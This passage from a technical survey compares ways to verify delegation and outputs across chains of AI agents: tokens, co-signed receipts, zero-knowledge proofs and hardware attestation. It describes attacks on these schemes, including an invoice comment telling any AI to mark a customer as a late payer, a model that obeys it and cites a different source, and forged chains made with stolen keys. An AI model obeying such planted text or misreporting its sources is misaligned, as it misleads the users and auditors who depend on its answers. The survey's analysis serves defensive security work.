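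Prakash tried six kinds of attack on AIP, 100 times each, and it rejected all 600 attempts. Some were attempts to use a tool that an earlier block had ruled out. The healthcare prototype that Donno and colleagues tested lacked this kind of protection. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds of attack, but not delegation beyond the permitted depth or delegation without a stated reason. The result for missing reasons somewhat overstates AIP's advantage, because AIP requires only that the reason is not empty, and an agent could hide its purpose by writing "task". In a test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, creating, extending and checking the tokens took 2.35 milliseconds out of 2,749, though everything except the model ran on one machine.

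The limit on scope is only partly a cryptographic guarantee, though Prakash calls it one. The signatures stop B from deleting A's limits, but C has to run the rules correctly to reject a block that widens the scope. *InterSAGE* (2026), which describes a competing protocol, makes a similar point about AIP's need for a rule engine at every hop. InterSAGE replaces the rules with signed sets of permissions, so C only has to check signatures and compute where the sets overlap. This leaves less room for error but still relies on C to carry out those steps.

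### The August 2026 draft on delegation chains

*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) aims for the same result with ordinary OAuth tokens. It is an individual Internet-Draft, still in progress, intended for WIMSE, the IETF's working group on identity for software that runs across several systems. Each hop has its own token, and the holder presents the whole series.

If $P$ is the authority in the parent token and $R$ is what the next agent requests, the child token gets

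$$P \sqcap R$$

where $\sqcap$ keeps only what both allow. The result can't exceed $P$, whatever the next agent requests. C does not assume that A calculated this correctly, and compares each token with its parent itself:

| | User's token for A | A's token for B | C's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Read or export | Read | Narrower |
| Quarter | Second or third | Third | Narrower |
| Maximum rows | 5,000 | 10,000 | Wider |
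| Expiry | 10:30 | 10:10 | Earlier |

C rejects the whole chain because of the row limit. It would also reject the chain if A had left the limit out, since a missing limit means unlimited rows. C treats any kind of limit it doesn't recognise as a refusal.

Each child token contains a SHA-256 hash of the exact data that the parent's signer signed. This prevents B from passing off another token that allows 10,000 rows as the parent of A's faulty token. C's full check has eight steps: the signatures, these hashes, each token's position in the chain, the narrowing of authority, the expiry times, proof that B holds the key named in its token, revocation, and whether the last token permits this query.

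Asor's draft requires the first token to verify under a trusted root key but does not specify whose key must sign the later ones. Suppose an intruder copies the chain from C's logs and adds a token that names their own key as the holder's. The intruder can easily compute the parent token's hash, keep the authority no wider than the parent's, and prove possession of the key. An implementation that accepted any valid signature on the new token would then accept the intruder's chain. The obvious remedy is to require the key named in each token to sign the next one.

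*An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents*, another individual Internet-Draft, by Hassan, also requires the receiving service to check every link, not just the last. Its rule for comparing scopes is much stricter than the one in Asor's draft, because two permissions match only if they are identical byte for byte. This prevents two services from interpreting a wildcard differently. But a user who grants "read invoices" has not granted "read third-quarter invoices", so A can narrow the permission to one quarter only if the user listed each quarter separately. Asor's draft allows prefixes and wildcards, which are more convenient but require A, B and C to agree on what they mean.

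None of these rules limits what several agents do in total. If A may read 5,000 rows and delegates to ten copies of B, each copy can receive a valid limit of 5,000, and together they can read 50,000. AIP budgets also cap each token separately instead of keeping a running balance. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists combined limits among the main unsolved problems. Enforcing them requires keeping a total across all the copies, which removes some of the advantage of checking tokens offline.

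Narrowing also leaves the parent token valid, so A keeps its wider authority after delegating. Asor relies on short token lifetimes and on revocation lists that C can store, so C may accept a revoked token until it fetches the next list.

### Signing what an agent released

A valid token shows that B was allowed to query C, but not that the list of late payers came from B. AIP's last block partly addresses this because it can hold a hash of the result. But by default the agent signs that block, so Prakash calls it self-reported and offers a signature from the delegator or an outside party as a stronger option.

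Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, give the job to the deployer's runtime instead. The agent neither holds the signing key nor fills in any of the signed fields, so text that hijacks the model can't make it sign a false receipt directly. When B produces its list, the runtime hashes the exact bytes and signs a record that includes:

- the hash of the output
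- the deployer, the agent instance and the times of creation and expiry
- a fresh nonce
- a reference to the parent record and the record's depth in the chain

The user's firm looks up the deployer's key in a list of approved deployers, checks the signature and expiry, and recomputes the hash from the text it received. It also rejects any nonce it has already seen. If C's receipt covers the correct invoice rows and B's receipt covers the wrong list, an investigator knows the error arose at B. B's receipt doesn't show whether B miscalculated or, for example, obeyed an instruction in an invoice, because the runtime would sign either result.

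Each receipt covers one complete output. The format has labels for sessions, conversation turns and tool calls, but the prototype has no sequence numbers, so it would not detect two genuine outputs presented in the wrong order.

### Linked lists, Merkle trees and co-signatures

Separate receipts don't prove a chain, because if each runtime signed only its own record, B's company could remove B's record and connect C's directly to A's, and both remaining signatures would still be valid. Liu and Yu compare three ways to prevent this.

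In the *linked list*, each record contains a hash of its parent's:

$$\text{previous} = \mathrm{SHA256}(\text{parent record})$$

The child's deployer signs its own record, which includes a hash of the parent's record. If someone removes or changes a record in the middle of the chain, the hash in the record below it no longer matches. The deployer also signs the record's depth in the chain, so nobody can cut records off one end and present the rest as complete.

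The *Merkle design* replaces the parent's hash with the root of a hash tree over all the records so far. This allows a short proof about one ancestor without showing the others. It gives no extra protection to a user who checks the full chain.

The third design is a *co-signed graph*. Wherever a chain crosses from one deployer to another, both sign the same description of the link:

$$\tau = \big(\text{purpose},\ \mathrm{SHA256}(\text{A's record}),\ \text{B's record}\big)$$

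The "purpose" is a fixed label that stops anyone from reusing the signatures in another protocol. B's record appears in full except for the list of signatures, which does not exist yet. B's deployer then signs the finished record. Links within one company need only that company's signature.

The difference matters if someone steals B's signing key. The thief could write a damaging report, sign it as B's output and claim that A had commissioned it. In the linked list, this requires a hash of A's record, which anyone who has seen that record can compute, and B's signature, which the thief can produce with the stolen key. The Merkle design fails in the same way, because the thief can recompute the root. In both designs, the hash shows that the child's record refers to A's, but not that A's company approved the child.

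With co-signing, the thief also needs A's signature on $\tau$. An old signature won't work, because $\tau$ contains all of B's record, including the nonce and the hash of the output. Liu and Yu prove that the thief can succeed only by forging A's signature or finding two inputs with the same hash, which should be practically impossible. The thief always succeeds against the other two designs. As with the custody of evidence, the protection depends on who signs rather than on the number of hashes.

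| The attacker's aim | Stolen key | Linked list | Merkle | Co-signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim a parent at another company | The child's | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| Change a parent after a child has referred to it | The parent's | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Rewrite the end of a chain within one company | That company's | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Invent a link between two companies | Both | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

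The failures in the last two rows are unavoidable without an outside record, because the thief can produce every signature that an honest party would have. All three designs also accept a harmful output if the runtime signed it, and none limits the number of children unless the deployer adds a rule and counts them.

Co-signing requires A's signing service to be online, and a refusal stops the process. The proof covers only links that A's company did not sign, so if the service signs every request, the thief can get a signature by asking for one. The service should therefore compare each request with the tasks that A actually sent out.

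Because $\tau$ includes the hash of B's output, A's company can sign only after B has produced that output. By then, B may already have read the invoices or changed the database. The company can withhold the receipt by refusing to sign, but only a check at C, such as a capability token, can stop the query beforehand.

### How the designs performed

Liu and Yu tested the checking software on 27,000 altered chains, and it accepted none of them. They inserted false records, removed records from the middle, moved records between chains, changed ancestors after the fact and added too many children. They tried each alteration 1,000 times per design against the chain checks alone, then repeated all but the extra children against the complete receipts. All the signing keys were secret. The results show that the software enforces its own rules on a fixed list of attacks, and Liu and Yu do not present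 them as a measure of security against other attacks.

They also ran a live workflow with three separate processes on one laptop. A parent found a child agent over A2A, the child called a tool over MCP, and a local Llama 3.1 model wrote the answer. Each setting had 30 tasks:

| Setting | Average time per task | Extra data | False parent claim with the child's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 770.8 ms | None | Nothing to check |
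| Linked list | 826.2 ms | 1,868 bytes | Accepted |
| Co-signed | 813.1 ms | 2,096 bytes | Rejected |

All 30 co-signed tasks passed the complete check and took on average 42.3 milliseconds longer than tasks without evidence. Creating the evidence accounted for 11.6 milliseconds and checking it for 16.7, so about a third of the difference came from something else.

Thirty runs are too few to rank the designs, because the language model alone takes nearly 700 milliseconds and its time varies from run to run. The table seems to show that co-signing is faster than the linked list, which is implausible because co-signing involves more signatures and an extra request to the parent. In a separate test of the chain checks, with 1,000 trials on chains of depth five, the linked list took 24.3 microseconds per check and the co-signed design took 499.2, both negligible compared with the model's time.

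All 1,000 valid co-signed paths passed in a cloud test with the two signers and a coordinator in separate Amazon data-centre zones. Creating the evidence took 3.7 milliseconds on average and checking it took 5.0. These times exclude the model, encrypted connections and any service for protecting keys. The software rejected a replayed record, an unregistered parent and a revoked key. One team controlled all the machines.

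The largest assumption in Liu and Yu's design is that the runtime is honest. They do not attest it. B's company could change the runtime to sign a list that B never produced, and every check would still pass. To rule this out, the user would need hardware evidence for the runtime and its signing key, with the key bound to the TEE as in the defense against relay attacks. She would then know which program signed the list, as well as which company.

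### Supply chains with a fixed plan

Software developers have a similar problem, because a program may pass through several people and machines before it reaches the user. In-toto is a framework for verifying those steps. The project's owner first signs a *layout* that lists the steps, such as compiling, testing and packaging, and who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record with hashes of the input and output files. A verifier can then detect a skipped step, a step performed by the wrong party, or a file that changed between steps.

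If a layout like this specified that C supplies the invoices, B analyses them and A writes the reply, the user could tell when C's record was missing. She could also check that the rows B received were the rows C released.

But as Liu and Yu point out, agents create delegations on demand, with no graph declared beforehand. Nobody could have listed B's unplanned call to the currency service in a layout. If the layout allowed B to call any service, checking against it would no longer reveal unexpected calls.

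The firm could specify part of the plan in advance, for example by requiring that all invoice data come from C. That would catch a substitute database, but the firm would need a separate rule for services that B finds during the task. Matching hashes also wouldn't show that B's list follows from C's rows. Someone can check a reproducible build by compiling the same source again and comparing the results, but B's model may produce different text from the same rows.

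### A valid proof about a false number

For some narrow questions, an agent can prove a statement about its data without showing the data. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a trading agent that has to show a risk agent that a client's order is within a $10 million limit. The risk agent doesn't need the amount, so the trading agent sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, which reveals only that the order is within the limit.

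The trading agent first *commits* to the amount $v$ by publishing

$$V = vG + rH$$

where $G$ and $H$ are fixed public elements of a mathematical group and $r$ is a random number that hides $v$. The agent can't later claim that $V$ contains a different amount. From $V$, the risk agent can compute a commitment to the unused part of the limit:

$$D = \text{limit} \cdot G - V$$

The trading agent then proves that the numbers inside $V$ and $D$ both lie between 0 and $2^{32}$, a range that fits amounts in cents. If $v$ were over the limit, the number inside $D$ would be negative. The group's arithmetic would wrap it around to a number far outside the range, making the proof impossible. A proof took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 to check, and was 608 bytes long. Each proof also depends on a nonce, the order's reference and the version of the rule, so nobody can reuse it for a different order.

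A compromised agent with a $12.5 million order, which is over the limit, can commit to $7.35 million instead and correctly prove that this number is under the limit. The proof doesn't show that the committed number came from the order system. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap.

The simplest remedy is to generate the proof next to the order system and have that system sign the commitment, so the trading agent never handles the amount. A second remedy runs the prover in a TEE and binds the proof to the TEE's hardware report. The report includes a hash of the commitment, the rule, the nonce and the order's reference, and the proof depends on a hash of the report, so neither can be paired with a substitute for the other. So far, Gopalakrishna has tested this only with a mock attestation authority. The test shows that the protocol works, but the tested setup provides no security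 because anyone can derive the mock authority's root secret.

Even real hardware would only show which program made the commitment. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves have no network connection, so the order data has to pass through the host machine, whose owner could replace the data. To prevent this, the program would need a connection to the order system that stays encrypted until it reaches the enclave, and the measured code would have to include the means of recognising that system. The order system could still contain a wrong amount.

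In the example chain, C could use such a proof to show B that a customer's debt is under a limit without revealing the amount. With several hops, each agent can check its own proof, or one combined proof can cover them all at a company boundary. Combining 16 larger proofs reduced their total size from 10,752 bytes to 928, but a combined proof leaves a less detailed record of what happened at each hop.

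The method works for limits, list membership and combinations of these. It can't establish that B fairly judged a customer's excuse for paying late. Proving that a model's computation was correct is possible in principle, but Gopalakrishna cites a time of about 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters.

### Which input changed the answer

Suppose all these records exist. C has signed the rows it released, and B's runtime has signed a hash of everything the model read and of the list it wrote. With $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the inputs and $r$ for the answer, the record is

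$$\big(H(x_1),\ \dots,\ H(x_n),\ H(r)\big)$$

The inputs include 200 invoices. Invoice 17 shows that a customer called Alder paid a week late. Invoice 80 has a comment from another customer that tells any AI system to list Alder as a late payer. Agent B's list of late payers includes Alder. The model may have compared the dates on invoice 17, or it may have followed the comment instead. The signed record would be the same either way, because the inputs and the answer are the same.

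An investigator could remove one input and run the model again. The influence of input $i$ is then the difference between two sets of probabilities:

$$\Delta_i = \mathrm{distance}\big(\Pr(r \mid \text{all inputs}),\ \Pr(r \mid \text{all inputs except } x_i)\big)$$

Each estimate takes many runs because the model's answers vary. With 20 runs for each of 200 invoices, the investigator needs 4,000 runs. The specialist agent in Prakash's test took an average of 1.7 seconds. At that speed, doing the runs one after another would take almost two hours.

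The result could still be misleading if invoice 17 and invoice 80 are each enough to put Alder on the list. Removing only one of them would change nothing, so both would appear to have had no influence. Removing both would reveal the effect, but 200 invoices form 19,900 pairs, and larger groups may matter too. The experiment also needs the original inputs, not just their hashes, and the same model that B used at the time.

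Asking B to cite its sources takes much less work, but the citation is another output of the same model. A model that obeyed the comment could cite invoice 17 instead, which happens to support the answer.

This makes one kind of authorisation rule hard to apply. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes that a system should check, before each action, whether the content that motivated the action was entitled to do so. The record can't identify that content. It can only rule out inputs that never reached the model, and only if the runtime recorded everything. A cautious system would therefore have to treat every input the model received as a possible cause. After reading a single comment from a customer, B would count as influenced by that customer for the rest of the task, and a strict policy would block most of what B was supposed to do.

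The user's firm can avoid much of this by giving the model less text. Ordinary code can compare due dates with payment dates, and its output depends only on the fields it uses. B's model would then receive a list of names to put into a sentence, so the comment on invoice 80 would never reach it.

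## What a compound attestation must prove, and how proposed records compare

A compound attestation has to join hardware evidence, delegation records and signed outputs into one claim about the whole chain. For example, B's signed list of late payers is of little use unless the user can connect the signature to an approved machine and verify that A asked B for the list.

### Nine conditions

Let the user be $a_0$ and the agents $a_1, \dots, a_n$, so that hop $i$ runs from $a_{i-1}$ to $a_i$. In the example, $n = 3$ and the agents are A, B and C. Agent $a_i$ has hardware evidence $E_i$ with measurement $m_i$, a signing key $k_i$ and a scope $s_i$. It reads inputs $x_i$ and returns an output $r_i$. Its hardware signs $E_i$ at time $t_i$, and the agent acts at time $u_i$. The claim is

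$$N \ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{i=1}^{n} \big(G_i \wedge M_i \wedge K_i \wedge F_i \wedge D_i \wedge S_i \wedge O_i \wedge R_i\big)$$

with

$$\begin{aligned}
G_i &:\ \text{a manufacturer's root certifies the key that signed } E_i \\
M_i &:\ m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i \\
K_i &:\ E_i \text{ contains } \mathrm{Hash}(k_i) \\
F_i &:\ 0 \le u_i - t_i \le W \\
D_i &:\ k_{i-1} \text{ and } k_i \text{ both sign } (a_{i-1},\, a_i,\, s_i) \\
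S_i &:\ s_i \sqsubseteq s_{i-1} \\
O_i &:\ k_i \text{ signs } \big(\mathrm{Hash}(x_i),\ \mathrm{Hash}(r_i)\big) \\
R_i &:\ \text{no revocation of } m_i,\ k_i \text{ or } s_i \text{ applies at } u_i \\
N &:\ \text{the records cover every hop that took place}
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_i$ is the set of measurements the user accepts for that agent, $W$ is the maximum age she allows, and $\sqsubseteq$ means "no wider than". Her key is $k_0$ and her authority is $s_0$.

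| | In words | A faulty chain that would pass without this condition |
|---|---|---|
| $G$ | A genuine chip signed the evidence | B's company writes a program that imitates TDX and signs the right measurement with a key of its own |
| $M$ | The agent runs a build the user accepts | B runs on a genuine TDX machine, but its build copies every invoice to a log |
| $K$ | The evidence contains the key that signs the agent's records | An ordinary server does B's work, signs with its own key and passes along an approved machine's report |
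| $F$ | The hardware signed the evidence shortly before the agent acted | B loads an unapproved adapter, which a new report would show, but A relies on yesterday's report |
| $D$ | The agent that hands over the task and the agent that takes it both sign the handover | A stranger sends B a request in A's name, and B's records name A as the party that asked |
| $S$ | No agent receives more authority than the one before it had | A may read one quarter's invoices but gives B permission to read five years of them |
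| $O$ | Each agent signs hashes of what it read and what it returned | B saves its list in a shared file, and somebody deletes a name before A reads it |
| $R$ | No withdrawal applied when the agent acted | The user's firm withdraws A's permission at 9:00, and A uses its unexpired token at 9:30 |
| $N$ | No hop is missing | B sends invoices to a currency service on an ordinary server and leaves the call out of the records |

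Each faulty chain meets the other eight conditions, so none of the nine follows from the rest.

Revocation is harder to judge than it looks in the table. Suppose a thief copies C's signing key on Monday, C answers B on Wednesday, and C's company discovers the theft on Friday. Every check passes on Wednesday. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* therefore requires verifiers to establish a record's status both at the time of the event and at the time of inspection. The parties' policy must specify how a late announcement affects earlier actions. On Friday, the user may have to withdraw a verdict that was correct under the rules on Wednesday.

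A missing hop leaves the user no signature to check, so something has to count each agent's calls. If measured code in each agent handles every outgoing connection, it can sign the number of calls along with the output, and the user can compare that with the number of records she receives. Without such code, she has to trust the agent's claim that it called nobody else.

### Checking the example chain once

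Suppose the user sends her question and a nonce at 10:00:00, and A's answer arrives at 10:01:00. With it come:

- four hardware reports (one each from A and C, two from B) and their certificates
- the two random numbers that A and B mixed into the nonce before passing it on
- three handover records, each with two signatures
- three output records, each with one signature, containing hashes of the agent's inputs, output and hardware evidence and a list of its outgoing calls

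Her firm's verifier then works through the conditions:

1. It checks the signatures on the four reports and follows the certificates to AMD, Intel and NVIDIA.
2. It compares the measurements with its reference values and confirms that B's TDX report contains the hash of B's GPU report.
3. It hashes the three signing keys and looks for each hash in the matching CPU report.
4. It recomputes the nonces. Each CPU report must be later than 10:00:00 because it contains a value derived from the user's nonce. It must also be earlier than the agent's output record, which contains its hash.
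5. It checks the six signatures on the handovers.
6. It compares A's scope with the user's, B's with A's, and C's with B's.
7. It looks for the hash of C's output among B's inputs and the hash of B's output among A's. The hash of A's output must match the answer on the user's screen.
8. It looks up revocations of the certificates, measurements, keys and permissions.
9. It compares the lists of calls with the handovers. The user made one call, A made one, B made one and C made none, which accounts for all three.

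The nonces and hashes in step 4 make trusted clocks unnecessary here. Each CPU report is made between the question and the answer, so it is at most a minute old when its agent signs the output. In a longer job the reports could be older, and a user who wanted a tighter limit would also need signed times.

The verifier has checked 13 signatures, not counting certificates: four on reports, six on handovers and three on outputs. For $n$ hops, of which $g$ end at a machine with a separate GPU report, the number is

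$$4n + g$$

Ten hops without GPUs need 40 signatures. The work grows with the total number of hops, not the depth of the chain. If A calls three agents and each of those calls three more, the chain is only three agents deep but has 13 hops and at least 52 signatures.

The total grows faster if every agent also wants proof about the agents before it. C, for example, may refuse to open the database until it has appraised both A and B. The user then appraises $n$ agents, and agent $a_i$ appraises the $i-1$ before it, which makes

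$$n + \frac{n(n-1)}{2} = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

appraisals, or 6 for three hops and 55 for ten. Computers check signatures quickly, so waiting for new reports is likely to take longer. At the EnclaveX average of 1.16 seconds, ten reports produced one after another would take about 12 seconds.

The user's final check comes too late to protect the invoices, so it can only confirm that each agent appraised the next before handing anything over.

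### Hardware-backed records for one agent

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a format for a signed record of how an agent ran. OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing products, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. In August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, announced that it would govern the format.

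The project's page, TRACE (2026), shows a sample record for an agent that processes payments on an AMD SEV-SNP machine. It is one Entity Attestation Token with fields for:

- the agent's identity and a public key
- the model's name and a hash of its weights
- the hardware platform and its measurement
- a hash of the policy, and whether the runtime enforced it
- the sensitivity of the data
- a hash of the tool calls and their number, which is three
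- how somebody built the software
- the verifier's result and a link to the policy behind it

The sample names a proprietary Anthropic model and gives a hash of its weights. If the model runs on the provider's servers, that hash is only an unverified claim by the provider.

TRACE's reference implementation, cMCP, is a gateway inside a TEE. The agent sends its tool calls to the gateway instead of directly to the tools. Before the gateway handles any calls, the hash of its policy goes into the hardware attestation. The gateway then allows each call, blocks it or removes part of it, and adds the decision to a log that it protects against changes. By default, it signs one record per session, though a deployer can configure it to sign one per call.

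Siddique, the OPAQUE executive who leads TRACE, explains in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (2026) that these records currently cover only the gateway. They show which tools the agent called, how the policy decided each call and which policy was in force. Coverage of the tool server is planned for a later phase. In the example chain, a gateway beside B could prove that B queried C under a certain policy, but nothing about the software at C.

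Siddique says OPAQUE's team has tested the verifiers on real reports, an AMD one from Microsoft's cloud and a TDX one from Google's. The team has not yet validated the TPM version in the same way. The tests show that the software can check real reports from single machines. The Linux Foundation says the first specification focuses on today's agent architectures and provides a foundation for multi-agent systems later. The sample record fits this description, since it has no nonce and no reference to a parent record. The user could hold valid records for A and B without knowing whether B's work was part of her job.

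Sokolov starts from a different kind of record, the *action evidence package*, which is a signed log entry containing an agent's action, the person or policy that authorised it, the inputs and tool calls, and the outcome. The agent's software writes the package, so a company that has altered the software can produce a well-formed package about events that never happened.

Sokolov's remedy combines the package with the RATS architecture, so that a TPM signs a hash of the outcome together with the verifier's nonce and the machine's measurements. In the experiment with an emulated TPM, a forged outcome failed verification against the valid signature from the original run. Including the outcome itself in the evidence is more direct than including a signing key, but it requires a new TPM signature for every outcome. With a signing key, one report would cover many outputs.

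The verifier returns two verdicts. One concerns permission, and its values are "authorised", "unauthorised" and "indeterminate". The other concerns the machine:

- "attested", if the measurements match
- "contested", if valid evidence shows different measurements
- "expired", if the evidence or something it depends on is out of date

If B had permission to read the invoices but ran a cheaper model, the result would be "authorised, contested". A single pass or fail would not show which part went wrong. The experiment produced three of the nine possible pairs, all with "authorised", because Sokolov wrote a test record that was authorised from the start.

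The design covers one agent and does not compare the permission with a parent's or look for missing hops. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), an Internet-Draft still in progress, proposes a more detailed log that could help detect missing hops. It defines signed records of messages, tool calls and reasoning traces, in a format that fits inside RFC 9334 evidence.

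### Records that several companies can add to

*When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* is a better fit for the links between agents. Its main proposal is a *trust-evidence envelope*. Whoever starts a job issues a manifest that names the job, the companies involved, the action, the party that will rely on the evidence, and that party's purpose in relying on it. Nobody can edit the manifest afterwards, so a correction is a new version that refers to the old one. Each company then adds its own signed statements about permissions, decisions or events. The paper calls these "attestations", although they need not involve hardware.

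No company can overwrite another's statement. Suppose B's records show that B blocked a query, while C's show that C released 5,000 rows to B. Both statements stay in the envelope, and the user's firm can add a challenge that identifies them, presents its own evidence and asks for a remedy. If the verifier can't settle the conflict, it has to leave it open. The manifest or a prior agreement should specify who decides in that case, and what happens when a service the verifier needs is unavailable.

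One of the paper's three scenarios closely resembles the example chain. An orchestrating agent delegates to a second company's agent, which may call a third company's tool. The envelope must contain a statement of authority for each delegation, policy decisions at each company boundary, records of execution, and links from each event to its cause. A verifier can use these to check whether every action stayed within the authority that the previous company passed on.

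The paper also notes that a compromised company in the middle of the chain can validly sign a record that omits a tool it used or includes an invented result, which the paper calls evidence laundering. Receipts from the other side of each transaction would expose some of these lies, but not if all the signers collude. Hardware evidence could make such deception harder, but the envelope doesn't require it. The paper describes no prototype. Its scenarios are thought experiments, and its test protocol is a proposal for later work.

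### Certificates and ledgers without hardware

AttestMCP doesn't attest a server's code. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) found that in the December 2024 version of MCP, a server declares its own capabilities and a client can't check them. AttestMCP adds a certificate that lists what a server may do. An authority run by a platform company such as Anthropic would issue it after checking that a commercial applicant controls its internet domain, or that an open-source maintainer controls the relevant package account. Neither check covers the software on the server. The sample certificate is valid for a year, so if C's company replaced all of C's code the day after receiving one, the certificate would still be valid.

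Each message also carries a timestamp, a nonce and an HMAC, an authentication code that both ends compute from a shared secret. The client rejects repeated nonces and messages more than 30 seconds old. B can use the HMAC to check that a message came from C, but can't use it to prove this to the user, because B also has the secret and could have computed a valid code for a message it made up. A third party two hops away needs a signature that only C can produce to verify where the message came from.

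Maloyan and Namiot implemented AttestMCP as an addition to the client and ran 847 attack scenarios with three language models from 2024. The share of successful attacks fell from 52.8 to 12.4 percent, and the median delay per message was 8.3 milliseconds, or 2.4 once the client had stored the certificate. The results for attacks that spread from one server to another need some care:

| Data flow between servers | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
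|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Only if the user agrees | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Forbidden | 8.7% | 61.8% |

AttestMCP asks the user by default, but elsewhere the paper reports AttestMCP's figure as 8.7 percent, which this table gives for a complete ban. A ban would stop B from combining C's invoices with exchange rates from another server. The experiments measure resistance to prompt injection and related attacks, so even the better figure doesn't show whether a user can verify a chain.

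*BlockA2A* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is designed for exchanges between agents. It gives each agent a decentralised identifier, an identity with its own keys that no single company has to issue. Agents anchor records of their interactions on a blockchain, and programs on the blockchain control who may do what. Another component flags agents that misbehave, halts their work and withdraws their permissions. Zou and colleagues built a version for Google's A2A protocol and report that it adds less than a second of delay.

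The shared ledger makes it hard for B's company to delete a record later or to show different histories to A and C, but it doesn't help with a call that B never recorded. An entry about B's output also doesn't show which program produced that output, because the identifier belongs to whoever holds the keys.

### The proposals compared

In this table, "emulated" means a test used an emulated TPM, and "specified" means the design covers a condition but the designers report no test of it.

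| Condition | TRACE | RATS with action evidence packages | Trust-evidence model | AttestMCP | BlockA2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine hardware | Tested with AMD and Intel reports | Emulated | Not required | No | No |
| Accepted measurement | Specified | Emulated | Not required | No | No |
| Key bound to evidence | Specified | Binds the outcome instead; emulated | No | No | No |
| Recent evidence | Time of issue, no nonce in sample | Nonce; emulated | Specified for signed statements | Tested for messages only | Partly |
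| Both sides authorise the hop | No | Records one authoriser | Specified | No | Partly |
| Scope no wider than the parent's | No | No | Specified | Fixed list per server | Partly |
| Signed inputs and outputs | Hash of tool calls | Output emulated, inputs specified | Specified | Codes that only the two ends can check | Records on a ledger |
| No revocation | No field in sample | Specified | Specified | Specified | Permissions only |
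| No missing hop | Number of tool calls | No | Gaps can be declared | No | Recorded calls only |

The proposals that measure software don't connect one agent to the next, and the one that specifies those connections most fully doesn't require measurement. Nobody has tested any of the five proposals on a chain of several agents with hardware evidence at every hop. Omega, which ties a result to an agent's code and model, also leaves out links between companies.

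The proposals fill each other's gaps, so combining them looks feasible. A, B and C could each issue a TRACE record with the user's nonce and a reference to its parent, and place it in a shared envelope. Handovers could use co-signatures like those of Liu and Yu, and permissions could be tokens whose scope can only narrow. The envelope would need little new cryptography, but three companies would have to agree on its fields, and each would have to run a gateway that its own agent can't bypass.

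### Room for evidence in MCP and A2A

Neither core protocol requires hardware evidence or defines a standard field for it. Both leave room for somebody to add one.

The MCP release of 28 July 2026 removed the opening handshake and the session identifier. Siddique writes that the information client and server used to exchange at the start now travels with each request, and that developers can add features through an extension framework without changing the core. An extension could therefore put a nonce in B's request and the matching report in C's reply. The release also strengthened authorisation and standardised identifiers for tracing a request from one system to the next. These could help an investigator connect the hops, but the companies still write the logs themselves.

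The new design complicates attestation because any request may now reach any copy of a server. Suppose C's company runs five enclaves behind a load balancer that sends requests to each in turn. If B attests one enclave and then sends five queries, four of them go to enclaves it hasn't checked. B could ask for evidence with every reply, but by then it has already sent the query. The five enclaves could instead share a key that they release only to one another after attestation, and B would have to check that their code enforces this. If the load balancer ends the encrypted connection, B's data passes through a machine that no attestation report covers.

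*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes an extension to MCP that lets a host decide which servers it may use, for how sensitive a task, and which of their tools are allowed. The server's rules are in a document at a standard address. Metere, whose company makes an agent called Enclawed, wanted the agent to use Google's mail and calendar servers safely without changes to MCP. The extension is easy to adopt because a host without it ignores the document and works as before, but an agent that ignores it gets no protection.

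In A2A, agents publish an *Agent Card*, which describes their skills, address and supported extensions. A deployer can sign the card, and an extension could point to hardware evidence. The signature shows who published the card but doesn't show what software answers at the address. *A2A Trust* (2026), an Internet-Draft from August, states that no current standard fully addresses the provenance of agents in multi-hop chains.

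### Is the list complete?

*Principles of Remote Attestation* (Coker, Guttman and colleagues, 2011) sets out five principles for a target that proves its state to an appraiser. These principles can serve as an outside check on the nine conditions.

The first principle, *fresh information*, is that claims should reflect the running system. The conditions do not fully meet this, because they limit the age of the signature but not of the measurement. *Comprehensive information* means that the mechanism should be able to deliver a full account of the target. The conditions are weaker here too, because they require an accepted measurement but do not require it to cover the weights, the prompt or anything else in particular. A user has to write those requirements into her reference values.

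*Semantic explicitness* requires that a claim's meaning be clear enough for the appraiser to reason from it. None of the nine conditions ensures this. TRACE's sample record describes the data as "confidential" and the verifier's result as "affirming". A's company might use "confidential" for anything not on its website, and B's company only for medical records. The record links to the policy behind "affirming", which helps if the user reads it. Sokolov treats the match between the package's verdicts and the terms in current Internet-Drafts as provisional. The drafts' level "none", for example, means that the verifier asserts nothing. A program that treats "none" as a failure would refuse a sound agent, and one that treats it as the absence of problems could accept a bad one. It would be justified to add a tenth condition, that the parties use each field in the same sense.

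Under the principle of a *trustworthy mechanism*, an attestation mechanism should provide evidence that it deserves trust. The genuine-hardware condition provides this evidence only for the chip, but a compound attestation also relies on the code that counts outgoing calls, the verifiers, the signing services and the revocation lists. Even the chip may not deserve trust, because attestation keys can leak. Siddique says the equipment for TEE.fail, an attack that extracts these keys, costs less than $1,000.

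One of the nine security goals that Forough and colleagues use in their survey is resistance to side channels, such as the timing of a program's memory accesses, through which secrets can leak. The nine conditions don't cover this, so they could all hold while another program on C's machine used a side channel to work out parts of the invoices.

Coker and colleagues' principles concern a single target, so they don't cover who authorised a hop, whether the scope grew or whether a hop is missing. An attestation of a chain must cover these points as well as satisfy the principles.

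### Full evidence and constrained disclosure

Their remaining principle, *constrained disclosure*, lets the target control which measurements it sends to which appraiser. This conflicts with the conditions because the user wants full evidence from every hop, while B's company may prefer to hide its firmware version and suppliers.

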